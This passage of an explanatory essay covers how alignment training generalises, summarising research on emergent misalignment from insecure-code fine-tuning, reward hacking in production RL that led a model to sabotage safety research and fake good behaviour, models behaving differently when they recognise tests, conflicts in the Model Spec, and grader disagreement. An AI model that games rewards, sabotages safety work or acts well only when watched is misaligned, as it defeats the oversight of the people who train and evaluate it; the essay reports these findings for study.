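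A root-level rule in the October version of the Model Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Mowshowitz welcomes the section but finds it odd that the rule mentions only *side* effects. Testing whether models follow the rule is as hard as testing the behaviour it is meant to secure, since a model might follow it only in tests it recognises.

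### Narrow training with broad effects

Despite these successes, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, as happened with Sonnet 4.5.

Training on a narrow task can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security holes. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that AIs should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

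Whether the model became broadly misaligned depended on the context of the bad code. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same security holes, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. Unlike secretly giving someone dangerous code, supplying it for a lesson isn't evidence of bad intent.

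Later work supports this reading. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to toxic characters in the model's original training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

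In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect without training on bad advice or insecure code. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agent tasks. When the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but developed little of the other misbehaviour.

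These results all make sense if a model learns whichever explanation of its training examples is easiest to learn. Refusing to blackmail someone can come from good character or from a habit of refusing in one kind of story, and insecure code can come from malice or from a teacher trying to help. Giving the model the reason for the behaviour, through documents, reasoning or the surrounding prompt, can change which explanation it learns. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour more when the training prompt urged the model to be ruthless, because the model then had to learn to behave well despite its instructions.

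This account explains the results after the fact, but developers can't yet use it to predict how far a new dataset's effect will spread. The evidence is also much stronger for some parts of it, such as the classroom control, than for the idea that models learn whole characters.

### Contradictions and gaps in the document

A model that generalises perfectly from its document will still reproduce the document's faults. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such faults automatically. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests in which the two values conflicted. One request was for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another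 model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).

The researchers looked for requests on which the models disagreed most, measured by the standard deviation of the scores. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the 2025 Model Spec. If five very different answers all break the spec, there may be no answer that follows it. All five models broke the spec on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

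Some failures came from direct conflicts in the document. One principle required models to assume that users have good intentions, while safety rules required them to withhold risky information, and the document didn't specify what to do when a request might serve either research or harm. Other failures came from too little guidance. When a user in a dangerous neighbourhood asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative, but all the answers counted as equally compliant.

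Models used as graders also apply the same rules differently. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because leaving out established science made the course inaccurate. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

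Zhang and colleagues summarise the agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, two graders agreed on 72% of the answers. Overall, they flagged about 40%, and random flagging at that rate would produce agreement 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0.20/0.48 ≈ 0.42, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. When such grades are used as training rewards, the choice of grader affects what the model learns. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise notes that ambiguous principles leave annotators and training algorithms wide discretion.

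The 9.7% doesn't measure how often the Model Spec fails in everyday use, because every request was designed to cause a conflict. Five models can also fail together because they share a weakness, even when the document is clear. The method will also miss most faults that lead every model to behave alike. The study is best used to find passages that need rewriting, and OpenAI has since revised the text several times.

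A revision needs examples that settle hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, every principle supports the same answer, so they don't show which principle should take priority when principles conflict.

### Checking that it worked

This remedy needs a document that settles likely conflicts, varied training examples that include good reasons, and graders whose judgements people have checked. It also needs tests that the model cannot have memorised during training.

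Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's own compliance test, which uses 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation has a note on what compliance means in that case, because the grader made more mistakes when it had only the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The margin of error is almost three points, so the last two may be equally good. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, and may have favoured answers that matched its own reading of the rules. The conversations are mostly simple and everyday, without tools or attempts to trick the model, so a high score is weak evidence of how agents behave under pressure.

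To find out whether training has carried over, a developer should go further:

1. Before training, set aside situations that differ from the training data in format, role *and* moral problem. If the training covers advice about breaking rules, the tests could include an agent that has to report its own mistake.
2. Train a comparison model without the new data, and give both models the same tests. Check that the new training has not changed behaviour on unrelated subjects, as insecure code did.
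3. Ask people who did not design the training to audit both models with scenarios of their own. If the developer's test improves and the audit doesn't, the model has probably learned the test.
4. Estimate how often the model recognises a test. Rebuild the most artificial scenarios from real tasks, then compare its behaviour when it does and does not seem suspicious.
5. Have several graders judge the answers, and let people settle the disagreements. If people also disagree, rewrite the document before training again.

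If the developer later trains on a scenario that the model failed, the auditors have to replace it with a new one.
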